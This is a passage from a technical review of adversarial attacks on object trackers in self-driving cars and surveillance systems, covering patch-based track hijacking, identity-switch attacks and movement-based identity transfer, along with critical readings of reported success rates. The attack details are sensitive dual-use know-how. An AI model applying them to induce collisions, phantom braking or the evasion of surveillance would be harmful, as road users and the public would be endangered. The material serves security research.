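Jia and colleagues tested the attack on the same 20 BDD100K driving clips as the erasure baseline. Their tracker combined a constant-velocity Kalman filter with IoU matching, chosen because Apollo and Autoware also match boxes this way. Across the usual range of noise settings, hijacking took two to three consecutive frames on average, and with three frames the success rate was close to 100%. This fits the condition above, under which gains of 0.5 and 0.2 also require three frames.

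A single frame was enough in 10 of 20 clips (50%) with the measurement noise set to 0.1, and in 6 of 20 (30%) with it set to 0.01. The lower setting should have produced the higher rate, because it gives the false box more influence on the filter. With only 20 clips, the difference may well be chance.

Move-in attacks generally needed fewer frames than move-out attacks. Jia and colleagues attribute this to a parked car drifting outwards in the image as the camera approaches, which makes an inward push a bigger change of velocity than an outward one. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the filter has correctly estimated a steady drift, the prediction and the real box both follow it, and the gap between them after the attack is the same whichever way the false box was shifted. But a parked car's drift speeds up as the camera gets closer, so a constant-velocity prediction lags behind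 on the side nearer the road, which helps a move-in attack.

The number of frames hardly changed with $R$ and $H$, and it could not have changed much, because the test of success is only whether the real box still matches a track when the attack stops. With $R = 5$ and $H = 2$, a successful hijacking leaves a stray track for a sixth of a second and delays the real car's new track until its second detection. This counts the same as a hijacking that lasts two seconds, although it gives a planner much less time to react. Since deployed systems tend to use small values of $R$ and $H$, a near-perfect success rate on this test does not mean that an accident is almost certain.

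### Whether a patch can produce the false box

All these results assume that the detector reports the box the attacker needs. Jia and colleagues describe how to compute a patch that produces this box, but they report how many frames the patch has to succeed in, not how often it would succeed. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper for a symposium on vehicle security, pointed out that the earlier study had not evaluated its method of generating patches.

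The same four researchers and two others went further in *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), writing that Jia and colleagues had set the box positions by hand in their evaluation instead of producing them with adversarial patches. When they reproduced the patch method from the earlier paper's appendix, it succeeded in 20.69% of digital tests and in none of their road tests. Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote both the 2020 paper and *ControlLoc*, which makes this account of the first evaluation more credible.

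The 20.69% success rate probably understates what the older method can do. It represents 149 successes in 720 trials, which matches the number of combinations of 20 clips, four detectors, three noise settings and three values of the weight $\lambda$. An attacker would use only the best weight, which was 10. Even if all 149 successes came at that weight, its success rate would be 62% (149 of 240), still well short of the near-100% that Jia and colleagues reported with hand-placed boxes.

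Ma and colleagues observed that the patch erased the false box along with the real one when $\lambda$ was low. When it was high, the detector's output either barely changed or contained several boxes. The losses in the 2019 preprint suggest why. Both losses cover the same candidate boxes, namely all those that contain the centre of the desired false box. For a candidate with confidence $C$, $L_1$ includes $C^2$ and $L_2$ includes $(1-C)^2$, and the weighted sum of these two terms is smallest at

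$$C = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This is 0.09 for a weight of 0.1, 0.5 for a weight of 1 and 0.91 for a weight of 10. Since the formula is the same for every candidate, changing the weight raises or lowers all their confidences together, but the attacker needs exactly one confident box.

The results from hand-placed boxes are still useful as an upper limit because they show how quickly the tracker fails when an attacker fully controls the detector's output. *ControlLoc* uses the same idea as a benchmark called "maximum attack capability".

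### Alternating the two losses

The 2023 paper contains the first version of the improved method. Ma and colleagues tested it on ten BDD100K clips in which the victim's car was closing in on the target. They digitally added a different patch to the back of the target in each of two frames. The attack succeeded in 90% of clips with the detector YOLOv3 and in 80% with Apollo's camera detector. The difference is only one clip, but Ma and colleagues give a plausible reason for it. Apollo's detector searches the image on one grid, while YOLOv3 uses three of different fineness, so the attacker has fewer candidate boxes to choose from with Apollo's detector.

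*ControlLoc* keeps the central idea and adds a way to choose where the patch goes. An optimisation first looks for the part of the car's rear where altered pixels have the most effect on the desired outcome. It assigns each part of the area a value between 0 and 1, then slides a patch-sized window across these values to find the best position. This takes 20 iterations. With patches of equal size, the attack succeeded 85% of the time at the chosen position and 20% at a random position on the rear of the car. An earlier version of the paper, *ControlLoc* (2024), reports that the method tends to put the patch on the side of the car opposite the direction the box should move.

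The algorithm next chooses a target position for the false box by moving a copy of the real box in the attack direction in small steps until its overlap with the real box falls to the tracker's minimum. For a box 100 pixels wide and a minimum IoU of 0.3, the last acceptable position in one-pixel steps is 53 pixels away. The attacker needs to know this minimum, but not the filter's settings or current prediction, which the method of Jia and colleagues requires. The attacker still needs full knowledge of the detector.

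The algorithm then selects the candidate boxes. Detectors such as YOLO divide the image into cells, and each cell proposes boxes for objects centred in or near it. In many detectors, these proposals start from a few preset shapes called anchors. *ControlLoc* finds the cell that contains the centre of the desired false box and picks the anchor that overlaps that box most. The attack tries to raise the confidence of this candidate only and lower the confidence of the candidates around the real box. On a grid of 32-pixel cells, a false box 50 pixels to the side is centred one or two cells away from the real one, so the attack can treat the two separately and avoid the conflict in the older losses.

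The remaining difficulty is giving the chosen candidate both high confidence and the right position and size. A score loss $L_s$ raises the confidence of the false box and lowers that of the boxes to be erased. A regression loss $L_r$ measures how far the false box is from its target in overlap and centre position. Earlier methods add such losses with fixed weights. When Ma and colleagues tried this with weights of 1, 10 and 100 on the score loss, the false box hardly gained any confidence. With a weight of 1,000, it gained confidence, but its position stayed wrong.

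They attribute the failure to the false box's low starting confidence, which gives the optimiser only a weak gradient to follow. The term in the score loss that raises the false box's confidence $c$ is $(1-c)^2$. If the detector calculates $c$ with the usual sigmoid function, the gradient with respect to the network's raw output has magnitude $2c(1-c)^2$. This is 0.02 at a confidence of 1% and peaks at 0.30 at 33%, so the gradient is weakest at the start, when the box is furthest from being detected. The position loss has a strong gradient and dominates the sum, so the optimiser can produce an accurately placed box that the detector discards for low confidence.

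*ControlLoc* alternates the losses instead of adding them:

$$L = \begin{cases} L_r & \text{if the detector reports the false box and none of the boxes to be erased} \\ L_s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The optimiser first works only on confidence until the false box is the only one reported around the car, then adjusts the box's position and size. If an adjustment makes the false box disappear or the real one return, the optimiser goes back to working on confidence. This also avoids changing the patch to raise a score that is already high enough. A further term keeps the patch smooth. For the road tests, the optimisation also includes random changes in colour and viewing angle, so that the patch does not depend on one exact view.

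### Digital results

Ma and colleagues combined four detectors with four trackers and tested each pair on 20 clips from BDD100K and 20 from KITTI, using half the clips for move-in attacks and half for move-out attacks. The average success rate was 98.1%, and successful attacks took an average of 2.8 frames. The patches covered about 12% of the target car's pixels. All 16 combinations were vulnerable, with only modest differences between the trackers.

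The average covers 640 trials, but these are not fully independent because they reuse the same 40 clips, and all the clips were chosen to suit the attack. The trials do show that a patch can produce the boxes that Jia and colleagues placed by hand, at least when the attacker can edit the video. Jia and colleagues found an advantage for move-in attacks, but in these trials move-in and move-out attacks took about the same number of frames (2.8 and 2.7).

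Ma and colleagues also surveyed the top 15 trackers with published code on the pedestrian benchmark MOT17 and found that 13 use a hit count and a reserved age. They conclude that the weakness is general. The survey supports this for research trackers but provides little evidence about the software in commercial cars.

The conclusion may not extend to networks that detect and track objects in one step. Bouzidi and colleagues argue that attacks on a Kalman filter's predictions, including hijacking, do not apply to these networks, though they found other weaknesses.

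### Road tests with a monitor

In tests with a real vehicle, Ma and colleagues mounted a 32-inch monitor on the back of a car and played an ordinary advertisement. They inserted one frame with a patch that shifts the car's box and three frames with a patch that hides the car. They filmed the screen from an approaching vehicle along four paths about a metre apart, in three kinds of light and against six backgrounds. They recorded five clips for each of the 72 resulting scenarios and ran them through Apollo's detector and tracker. The attack's average success rate was 79%. The older patch method failed in every scenario under the same conditions.

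Averaged over the six backgrounds, the success rates were as follows:

| Path and type of attack | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1, move-out | 60% | 70% | 53% |
| Path 2, move-out | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Path 3, move-in | 80% | 97% | 87% |
| Path 4, move-in | 77% | 100% | 80% |

Move-out attacks, which could lead to a collision with the attacker's car, were less reliable than move-in attacks (70.5% against 87%). The attacks worked better in cloudy weather. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the screen displaying the patch, which looks dimmer in strong sunlight and produces glare at night. The background made little difference.

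These results are much stronger than a digital test could provide, because the patch had to work when shown on a screen and filmed from a distance. The conditions still favoured the attacker in some ways, since Ma and colleagues knew the detector completely, could record the road in advance, and drove at a constant speed in a controlled area. They describe *ControlLoc* as the first effective physical hijacking attack on a complete system with a detector and a multi-object tracker. AttrackZone, an earlier physical attack that used a projector, targeted single-object trackers.

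The need for a monitor is less clear than the published paper suggests. The paper states that printed patches are insufficient because the attack has to change what it shows from frame to frame, but the 2024 version reported a road test in which printed patches succeeded in 77.5% of cases. The patches were 29 inches square and were placed on the back of a sedan. The test took place in and on top of a parking structure and covered eight scenarios with five clips each.

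In the worked example, suppose a fixed patch keeps the false box exactly 50 pixels from the real one. With gains of 0.8 and 0.4, the successive predictions are off by 60, 68, 62, 56 and 53 pixels, then settle near 50 as the false velocity fades. The real box fails to match if the patch stops working after one to four frames, but matches again if it stops after five. A printed patch can therefore hijack a track if it loses its effect at the right moment, for example because the viewing angle changes, while an attacker who uses a monitor can control that moment.

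### From a stray track to a crash

Ma and colleagues tested how a hijacked track affects a car's driving by running Apollo in the LGSVL driving simulator, with other traffic, pedestrians, rain and fog. They modelled how far, how fast and for how long the tracks had moved in the road tests, and injected those displacements into the system instead of having Apollo process images of the patch. The results therefore show how Apollo's planning and control react to a hijacked track, but not whether the whole attack would work from camera to brakes.

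The published paper gives two sets of figures for the simulation and does not reconcile them. The 2024 version contains a third set, from a smaller experiment at 20 and 40 km/h.

| Where the figures appear | Unnecessary emergency stops (move-in) | Collisions (move-out) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, abstract | 96.3% | 72.5% | 84.4% |
| 2025 paper, results | 82.9% | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| 2024 version | 91.3% | 71.3% | 81.3% |

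The lower figures in the results section are safer to use because they appear with the experiment they describe, which consisted of ten runs of each scenario over a range of speeds. The three collision rates agree closely, so the discrepancy is mainly in how often the car stops unnecessarily. Runs without an attack had no collisions or unnecessary stops.

Move-out attacks generally worked better at higher speeds, because a slow car may not reach the obstacle before the attack's effect wears off. Move-in attacks worked less well at high speed, because the victim may pass before the stray track has moved into its lane. The average displacement from the road tests was large enough for almost all speeds on the first three paths, but too small on the fourth at 70 km/h.

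The collision rate depends heavily on how long the real car is missing from the injected tracks. With $H = 6$, the tracker confirms the car again 0.2 seconds after the attack, during which a victim travels 0.6 metres at 10 km/h and 3.9 metres at 70 km/h. If the car stayed missing for the two seconds that the stray track survives, the victim would travel 5.6 metres and 39 metres at those speeds. The longer gap explains a collision rate above 70% much more easily, but a single hijacking produces such a gap only if something also prevents the real car from getting a new track.

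The 72.1% figure may overstate the chance that a given attempt causes a collision. If Ma and colleagues injected only the displacements from successful hijackings, the chance that a move-out attack hijacks the track and causes a collision would be about 51% (72.1% of the 70.5% success rate on the road). The risk could be lower still in a car with other sensors, because in their tests a fusion system that relied mainly on LiDAR often corrected the false position.

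## Switching identities by altering the image

In an identity switch, the tracker still follows the object but gives it a different number. Every box can be in the right place, whereas in a successful hijacking the track leaves its object and reports a false position. Let $f_t(O)$ be the number of object $O$ in frame $t$. A switch occurs at frame $\tau$ if $f_t(O) = i$ just before $\tau$ and $f_t(O) = j \neq i$ afterwards. If $j$ is a new number, the object loses its history. If $j$ belonged to a second object, the first inherits the second's history. If the second also receives $i$, the two have exchanged tracks.

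### What a false history does

Driving software predicts each object's movements from its past path, as Jia and colleagues explain, so a false history can mislead the planner even when all the bounding boxes are correct. In an illustration by Wang and colleagues, a car stops needlessly for pedestrians moving parallel to it because the predictor wrongly expects them to enter its path.

Suppose a simple predictor averages each person's velocity over the last two seconds. One pedestrian walks towards the kerb at 1.5 metres a second, another walks along the pavement, and the tracker swaps their ID numbers as they pass. Half a second later, only a quarter of the history recorded under the first pedestrian's new number is their own, so the predictor calculates their speed towards the road as about 0.4 metres a second. If they are 1.5 metres from the kerb, they will reach it in one second, but the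 predicted time is four seconds. Two seconds after the swap, the history is all their own and the prediction is no longer affected. The swap would not have affected the prediction at all if the two had been walking side by side at the same speed. In a surveillance system that follows a suspect by number, however, the error would be permanent, because the system would keep following the wrong person.

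Most studies measure none of this. Wang and colleagues point out that papers on hijacking and on identity switching both test whether the object has a new number after the attack. The success rate therefore measures how often the attack broke a track and gives little information about the object's new history.

### Exchanging two people as they pass

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, attack when a tracker is most likely to confuse two people even without an attack. Their algorithm starts only once the target has had a track for more than ten frames and its box overlaps another person's with an IoU above 0.2. For two boxes 50 pixels wide, this means the centres are less than 33 pixels apart.

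The main target is FairMOT, which matches boxes to tracks by a weighted sum of position and appearance, so the attack alters both. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the stored appearance of the two tracks, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the re-identification features of the two people in the new frame. The attacker changes the pixels to reduce

$$L = \cos(a_1,f_1) - \cos(a_2,f_1) + \cos(a_2,f_2) - \cos(a_1,f_2),$$

which makes each person look less like their own track and more like the other one.

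A second loss moves the boxes. FairMOT's detector produces a map of how likely each point is to be the centre of a person, with one cell for every four pixels. The attack lowers the values around each true centre and raises those one cell closer to the other track's predicted position. Over 60 rounds of optimisation, it moves the new centre eight times, one cell at a time, for a total of about 32 pixels, roughly the distance between the two people in the example. Another term matches the sizes of the boxes.

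The algorithm stops altering a frame when the tracker makes the intended mistake or after 60 rounds. If the target still has its old track, the algorithm then alters the next frame. Once the identities have been exchanged, the tracker's normal updates reinforce the error. In each frame, FairMOT keeps 90% of the stored appearance and takes 10% from the new box, so after seven frames more than half of the stored appearance comes from the wrong person.

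Lin and colleagues tested this on three sets of pedestrian videos and compared it with an attack that only hides the target. They allowed at most 20 attacked frames. The numbers in brackets are the average number of frames per successful attack.

| Videos | FairMOT, exchange | FairMOT, hiding | ByteTrack, exchange | ByteTrack, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2DMOT15 | 93.3% (4.3) | 92.8% (6.4) | 89.9% (4.1) | 85.1% (6.0) |
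| MOT17 | 91.0% (4.7) | 82.8% | 91.1% (4.2) | 70.4% (6.0) |
| MOT20 (dense crowds) | 96.5% (3.9) | 84.0% (6.8) | 94.8% (3.5) | 61.9% (7.3) |

Lin and colleagues claim a success rate of over 95% in their abstract, but only one of the six combinations reached it, and the average over all 6,704 attacked tracks is about 94%. These rates cover only people who met the overlap condition, about 80% of the total in most scenes and 90% in dense ones. An attack also counted as a success if the target merely left its original track. The paper shows one example in which two people exchange tracks until the end of the video, but the table does not show how often that happened.

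The figures for hiding differ greatly from the 3.45% that Zhou and colleagues reported for three frames of erasure against ByteTrack on MOT17. Zhou and colleagues erased everybody at once, at a fixed point in each clip, whereas Lin and colleagues hid one person for up to 20 frames while somebody else stood in almost the same place, so the hidden person's track could pick up the neighbour's box. Much of the success in the table probably comes from this choice of moment, and Lin and colleagues argue that the timing of an attack matters more than the method.

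Box positions mattered more than appearance. On MOT17, the success rate against FairMOT was 90.0% without the appearance loss and 81.2% without the loss that moves the boxes. Appearance may still matter, because FairMOT reads a person's features at the centre of the box, so an attack that moves the centre onto the neighbour also changes the features.

### Surrounding the target with false boxes

The false-negative-and-false-positive attack by Zhou and colleagues needs only one person in the image. It erases that person's real bounding box and adds four slightly smaller false ones, each shifted towards a different corner. For a box of 100 by 80 pixels, the default settings give false boxes of 80 by 64 pixels, shifted by 20 pixels sideways and 16 up or down. Each false box has an IoU of 0.43 with the original, enough for ByteTrack or SORT to match it to the old track. The IoU between any two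 false boxes is at most 0.33, so the detector does not discard them as duplicates.

One of the false boxes inherits the old number, and the other three start new tracks. When the real box returns, four tracks compete for it. Let $\tilde d_a$ be the false box that best fits the old track, $\tilde d_b$ the one that best fits the returning box $d_{t+1}$, and $d_{t-1}$ the last real box before the attack. Apart from the tracker's minimum overlap, which both matches have to meet, the conditions for a switch are

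$$a \neq b \quad \text{and} \quad \text{sim}(d_{t+1}, \tilde d_b) > \text{sim}(d_{t+1}, d_{t-1}),$$

where sim is the tracker's measure of similarity, such as IoU. The second condition stops the object from simply going back to its old track.

If all four tracks have an equal chance, the old one wins a quarter of the time and the attack succeeds in 75% of cases. Against CenterTrack, which has no Kalman filter and starts a new track at the first detection, the attack came very close to this rate, with 74.4% on MOT17 and 75.1% on MOT20 after one attacked frame. ByteTrack and SORT need a second detection to start a track, and Zhou and colleagues attacked them for three frames. The success rate against ByteTrack rose from 85.0% on MOT17 to 88.6% in the denser crowds of MOT20, and against SORT it rose from 78.3% to 87.6%. Hijacking's success rate against both trackers fell from about 68% on MOT17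 to 58% on MOT20, because the shifted boxes overlap in a crowd and the detector suppresses many of them.

The attacker can raise the rate further by fitting the boxes to a particular tracker, but the gain does not carry over to other trackers. Boxes of 40 by 32 pixels, placed a little further out, switched 95.0% of identities in ByteTrack but only 11.9% in SORT, because boxes that small don't meet SORT's minimum overlap.

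In *Supplementary Materials for FnF Attack* (2023), Zhou and colleagues report that the attack had a success rate of only 4.65% against FairMOT on MOT17. After three attacked frames, the old track still holds 73% of its original appearance ($0.9^3$), so it resembles the returning person far more than the new tracks do. When Zhou and colleagues made FairMOT keep only half of the stored appearance in each frame, which leaves 12.5% after three frames, the success rate rose to 58.3%. When they kept the normal setting but made the false boxes look like the person they surrounded, it rose to 51.1%, so appearance features protect against false boxes only if the attacker doesn't manipulate those features too.

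Pang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Blinding and blurring the multi-object tracker with adversarial perturbations*, attack the class labels instead. According to Wu and colleagues, the blinding attack makes the detector label the target as background, and the blurring attack gives it a wrong label. Blinding removes the box, so blinding a few frames should have as little effect as any other erasure. Blurring could break an object's track without moving its box if the tracker matches boxes only to tracks of the same class.

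### Planting false appearance features

Briefly swapping two people's appearance does not switch their identities for long in DeepSORT, which compares each new box with the closest of a track's stored features. Each track still has features from the right person, so the identity numbers revert in the next clean frame. *BankTweak* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that prevents this reversal. It takes five frames and leaves the boxes where they are.

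In an example with two people, Ann has track 1 and Ben has track 2. In the first frame, the attacker alters both people's features so that they match nothing in either track's store. Appearance matching fails, so the tracker falls back on overlap and keeps both people on their own tracks. Their altered features enter the stores as decoys. In the second frame, the attacker makes Ann's features resemble Ben's, and Ben's resemble his own decoy. Ben matches track 2 through the decoy, Ann gets track 1 by overlap, and a copy of Ben's features enters Ann's store. In the third frame, the attacker does the same with the roles reversed.

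In the fourth frame, the attacker leaves Ben unaltered and makes Ann look like Ben's decoy. The distances between their features and the closest entry in each store are then as follows (0 means identical):

| | Track 1 (Ann's) | Track 2 (Ben's) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, disguised | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Ben, unaltered | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Ben still fits his own track best, but the correct pairing has a total distance of 0.92 and the swapped pairing only 0.14, so the Hungarian algorithm swaps their identities. Ben's real features are added to Ann's store, and in the fifth frame Ann's features are added to Ben's. From then on, both stores contain features from both people, the most recent entries decide the match, and the swap persists without further attack.

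On MOT17, the identity score IDF1 fell from 79.8 to 58.0 for DeepSORT and from 75.4 to 61.8 for StrongSORT. When Shin and colleagues left out the last two frames, DeepSORT's score fell only to 77.5. The attack adds no false boxes, so watching for a sudden jump in the number of objects would not detect it.

Shin and colleagues report that their attack is up to 11.8 times as damaging as that of Zhou and colleagues, though the lowest ratio in their six comparisons is 1.4. In all six, they set the trackers' limit on the distance between a box and a track's predicted position to its maximum, because they had found that a wider limit largely stops hijacking and the false-box attack with little loss of normal accuracy. But a wider limit also makes their own attack easier, since two people can exchange tracks only if each is within range of the other's track.

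### Making a transformer forget

Newer networks that detect and track in one step carry a vector for each tracked object, called a track query, from frame to frame instead of keeping a separate store of features. The number of queries is limited. Bouzidi and colleagues designed two attacks on these queries. One fills the unused queries with false objects that resemble known tracks, leaving fewer for real people. The other makes each object's vector as unlike its previous value as possible and shrinks it towards zero, so that the network no longer recognises the object.

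The second attack did the most damage to MeMOTR, a tracker with a long-term memory. On MOT20, altering a single frame at a time lowered HOTA from 69.6 to 37.7. The detection part of the score also fell, from 59.2 to 32.9, so the attack did more than switch identities. In one MOT17 video, MeMOTR dropped every track after one frame of the flooding attack and did not start new ones until 15 frames later.

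Bouzidi and colleagues' tables only partly support their claim that older attacks carry over poorly to these networks. Daedalus, an older attack that floods the detector with tiny boxes, beat the better of their two attacks or came within one point of it in five of ten combinations of tracker and dataset. Against MOTRv2 on MOT20, Daedalus lowered HOTA from 59.6 to 29.3, while their flooding attack lowered it to 29.6. Their methods had the largest advantage against MeMOTR on MOT20 and against Samba, which, like MeMOTR, has a built-in memory. For Samba on MOT17, their attack on memory had almost no effect without the term that makes successive vectors differ (a HOTA of 61.6, compared with 62.9 on clean video).

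### From recorded video to a live camera

In all of these digital tests, the attacker edits recorded frames and has unlimited computing time. The attack by Bouzidi and colleagues takes about three seconds per frame on a fast graphics card, around 90 times the length of a frame at 30 frames a second. Zhou and colleagues and Shin and colleagues use up to 150 rounds of optimisation per frame. Fewer can be enough, since the false-box attack still switched 69.5% of identities in ByteTrack after ten rounds. The attacker also needs full knowledge of the detector or the feature network, and access to the video feed. Shin and colleagues suggest intercepting the network traffic of a surveillance system that processes its video on a server, which seems more plausible than the same attack on a moving car.

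Attackers can use printed patterns without access to the camera's images. In *PapMOT*, Long and colleagues (2024) attacked several multi-object tracker designs with adversarial patches and reported that printed patches also worked in the real world.

Bouzidi and colleagues propose disturbing the camera, either with sound that shakes its image stabiliser and blurs the picture or with electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes. They simulated both within limits that earlier studies had measured on real cameras, and tuned the blur and stripes to make the tracker forget the objects it was following. With three disturbed frames, MOTR lost up to 19 points of HOTA on MOT20, and the other four trackers lost between 5 and 8. They compared these scores with clean video, not with ordinary blur of the same strength, so some of the loss may not come from the tuning.

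## Transferring an identity by moving in a chosen way

The identity attacks described so far all disturb the image. Wang and colleagues showed that a person can also confuse a tracker by speeding up or stopping at the right moment beside somebody else. They first presented this attack, AdvTraj, at a security conference in December 2024. It changes no pixels and doesn't interfere with the detector, so a defence that looks for adversarial patterns can't find it.

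The attacker's aim is to pass their own identity number to a chosen second person without any break in the track.

### What counts as a transfer

Let the attacker $a$ have the number $i$ and the target $b$ the number $j$. With $f_t$ again standing for the number an object has in frame $t$, an identity transfer at frame $\tau$ means

$$f_t(a)=i,\; f_t(b)=j \;\text{ for } t<\tau, \qquad f_t(b)=i,\; f_t(a)\neq i \;\text{ for } t\ge\tau.$$

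A transfer is harder to achieve than an ordinary identity switch because the tracker must keep the attacker's old number and assign it to one particular person. But it is less conspicuous because the suspect's track continues, whereas an operator might notice a track that ended in the middle of a square.

Wang and colleagues derive the attack from the rule by which the tracker matches boxes to tracks. Let $a$ and $b$ now stand for the detected boxes of the two people and $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ for the boxes that their tracks predict, and let $d$ be the matching distance, usually 1 minus the IoU. The Hungarian algorithm looks for the lowest total distance, so the two people exchange numbers if

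$$d(a,\hat b) + d(b,\hat a) < d(a,\hat a) + d(b,\hat b).$$

The exchange also requires that no third person's box be closer to $\hat a$ than $b$ is, or closer to $\hat b$ than $a$ is. Wang and colleagues leave these two conditions out of their optimisation because other people normally move steadily and fit their own tracks.

The attack assumes that the detector finds both attacker and target correctly. The attacker must also know the camera's position and angle and be able to watch the target. The two must belong to the same class, such as two pedestrians or two cars, so that their boxes are of similar size. Bewley and colleagues found that SORT copes with people passing in front of each other partly because IoU favours boxes of similar scale, but this helps much less when both people look equally large.

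### Why an abrupt stop confuses the matching

If the attacker moves quickly toward the target from behind and then stops suddenly, the Kalman filter's constant-velocity model predicts that the attacker will be further ahead, roughly where the target is.

Suppose all boxes are 50 pixels wide. The detector finds the attacker at 0 and the target at 30, while the attacker's track predicts 35 and the target's track predicts 20. The overlaps are then as follows:

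| IoU | Attacker's track (predicts 35) | Target's track (predicts 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's box (at 0) | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Target's box (at 30) | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The correct pairing has a total IoU of 0.84 and the swapped pairing has 1.25, so the Hungarian algorithm swaps the identities. Both swapped matches also exceed a minimum IoU of 0.3. From the next frame on, each track follows the other person.

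In the example, the target's own track is wrong by 10 pixels. The attack cannot work without some error of this kind, although Wang and colleagues don't mention it. The distance 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, so if the target's predicted and detected boxes coincide, $d(a,\hat a)$ can never exceed $d(a,\hat b) + d(b,\hat a)$. The swapped pairing then cannot have a lower total distance than the correct one, whatever the attacker does.

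The error can be fairly small, though. If the target's track predicts 26 instead of 20, the swapped pairing still scores higher, at 1.13 to 1.03. Four pixels is about twice the average horizontal movement per frame in the MOT17 pedestrian videos (1.93 pixels, according to Cao and colleagues). A detector can easily be off by that much when one person partly covers another.

The gap between the attacker's box and the prediction also depends on the frame rate. If the 50-pixel box is half a metre wide, the 35-pixel gap is 35 centimetres, which a person running at 3.5 metres a second covers in a tenth of a second. At 10 frames a second, a sudden stop therefore opens the whole gap in one frame. At 30 frames a second, the first frame opens a gap of only 12 pixels, and how much it then grows depends on how quickly the filter adapts. With the position and velocity gains of 0.8 and 0.4 from the hijacking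 example, it doesn't grow. With gains of 0.5 and 0.2 it peaks at 15 pixels, and with gains of 0.2 and 0.05 it reaches 31 pixels in the fifth frame.

Low gains help the attacker here because the track takes longer to reflect the stop, whereas high gains made hijacking easier. A developer therefore can't protect against both attacks just by changing the noise setting.

A gap of 15 pixels can still produce a swap, but only if the two people are closer together in the image. If the target is at 12 pixels and its track predicts 8, the swapped pairing outscores the correct one by 1.61 to 1.39. At that distance, one person covers most of the other, and a real detector may report only one of them.

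### How the attacker chooses each step

AdvTraj optimises the distances that go into the tracker's matching, which change smoothly as a person moves. It doesn't optimise the assignment directly because the assignment changes in jumps. Moving one centimetre to the left usually leaves every person with the same identity number, so there is no gradient to follow.

In each frame, the attacker looks for a displacement $\delta$ along the ground that minimises

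$$L(\delta) = d\big(a_t(\delta),\, \hat b_t\big) + d\big(\hat a_{t+1}(\delta),\, \hat b_{t+1}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $a_t(\delta)$ is the box the detector would report after the movement. To calculate it, the attacker treats their body as a three-dimensional box, shifts its eight corners by $\delta$ and projects them into the image using the camera's position, angle and lens properties. The outermost projected corners give the edges of the two-dimensional box. The term $\hat a_{t+1}(\delta)$ is the position the filter would predict for the attacker in the next frame if it received this box. The filter's update and prediction are linear, so the gradient also passes through them.

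The first term rewards the attacker for standing at the position predicted for the target. This isn't enough on its own, because an attacker who walks alongside the target also fits the attacker's own track perfectly. The second term therefore rewards movements that shift the attacker's next predicted position towards the target's. It compares two predictions because the attacker can't know exactly where the target will be in the next frame.

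Ordinary IoU causes one more difficulty. It is zero for all boxes that do not overlap, so it gives a distant attacker no indication of which way to go. Wang and colleagues use a variant that adds a term for the distance between the centres:

$$d = 1 - \text{IoU} + \frac{\rho^2}{c^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the distance between the two centres and $c$ is the diagonal of the smallest box that encloses both. For two boxes of 50 by 150 pixels whose centres are 100 pixels apart on the same row, $d$ is 1.22. If the attacker comes 10 pixels closer, it falls to 1.19, while 1 − IoU stays at 1.

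After a few steps of gradient descent, the algorithm shortens the displacement if it exceeds the permitted maximum, and the attacker moves. In the simulations with pedestrians, the maximum was 0.35 metres per frame at 10 frames a second, or 3.5 metres a second. AdvTraj plans only one frame at a time, which requires less computation than planning a whole path and lets it respond to the target's movements.

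The calculation still requires the camera's exact calibration and the three-dimensional positions of both people, which Wang and colleagues suggest measuring with a stereo camera on a drone or with LiDAR. The attacker also has to carry out each step precisely, which is why this version is meant for robots and self-driving vehicles.

### Results in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested AdvTraj in four CARLA scenes. In the surveillance scene, a fixed camera looked down on an open area from high up. In the two driving scenes, pedestrians either crossed in front of a stationary car or walked along the pavement while the car drove parallel to them at 20 km/h. In the fourth scene, two cars drove in adjacent lanes past a roadside camera. Each scene had 100 runs with random starting positions, and the tracker received exact bounding boxes from the simulator.

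The attacker planned every path against SORT, and the other five trackers then processed the same movements to test whether the attack transferred. One of them, Deep OC-SORT, adds appearance features to OC-SORT. A run with pedestrians counted as a success if the two people exchanged identity numbers and kept the new ones. The figures in brackets show how often numbers passed from one pedestrian to another in 100 runs on random crossing paths without an attack.

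| Tracker | Surveillance | Crossing | Parallel | Two cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT (white-box) | 100% (0%) | 100% (15%) | 100% (6%) | 83% |
| ByteTrack | 89% (0%) | 45% (16%) | 66% (5%) | 74% |
| OC-SORT | 92% (0%) | 69% (15%) | 69% (3%) | 80% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 93% (0%) | 74% (15%) | 80% (4%) | 83% |
| BoT-SORT | 74% (0%) | 78% (12%) | 79% (10%) | 56% |
| StrongSORT | 84% (0%) | 77% (6%) | 85% (2%) | 40% |

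The 100% success rate against SORT reported in the paper's abstract applies only to pedestrians. With cars, the white-box attack failed in 17 of 100 runs. The transfer to other trackers is still striking, because the planner did not account for their different filters, matching rules or appearance features. The target's walking speed made little difference. Against SORT, the attack failed only in a few runs with a fast target, when the attacker started too far away to catch up within 15 seconds.

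Wang and colleagues conclude that using appearance features can make a tracker more vulnerable if both people look the same, as they did in the main simulations with pedestrians. The results from the two driving scenes fit this conclusion, since ByteTrack and OC-SORT, which ignore appearance, resisted the attack better than the other three transfer targets. In the surveillance scene, however, ByteTrack and OC-SORT did worse than BoT-SORT and StrongSORT. When Wang and colleagues replayed the attacks with 25 combinations of clothing, the attacks remained effective against trackers that use appearance.

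### Two manoeuvres for people

To find an attack that people could carry out, Wang and colleagues generated many attacker paths against a target walking steadily in a straight line and looked for common patterns. Whatever the starting position, the attacker first closed in on the target's path, then moved in the same direction as the target while abruptly changing speed. From these patterns they derived two manoeuvres that need no calculation.

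An attacker who starts behind the target uses Go-and-Stop, as in the worked example. They approach quickly and stop suddenly just behind the target, so that their track overshoots towards the target's position. An attacker who starts ahead uses Stop-and-Go. They wait near the target's path and, as the target passes, set off quickly in the same direction. Their track lags at about the target's position, while they are already where the target's track predicts the target will be. In the computed version of Stop-and-Go, the attacker walks towards the target and then reverses sharply, which Wang and colleagues considered too hard for a person.

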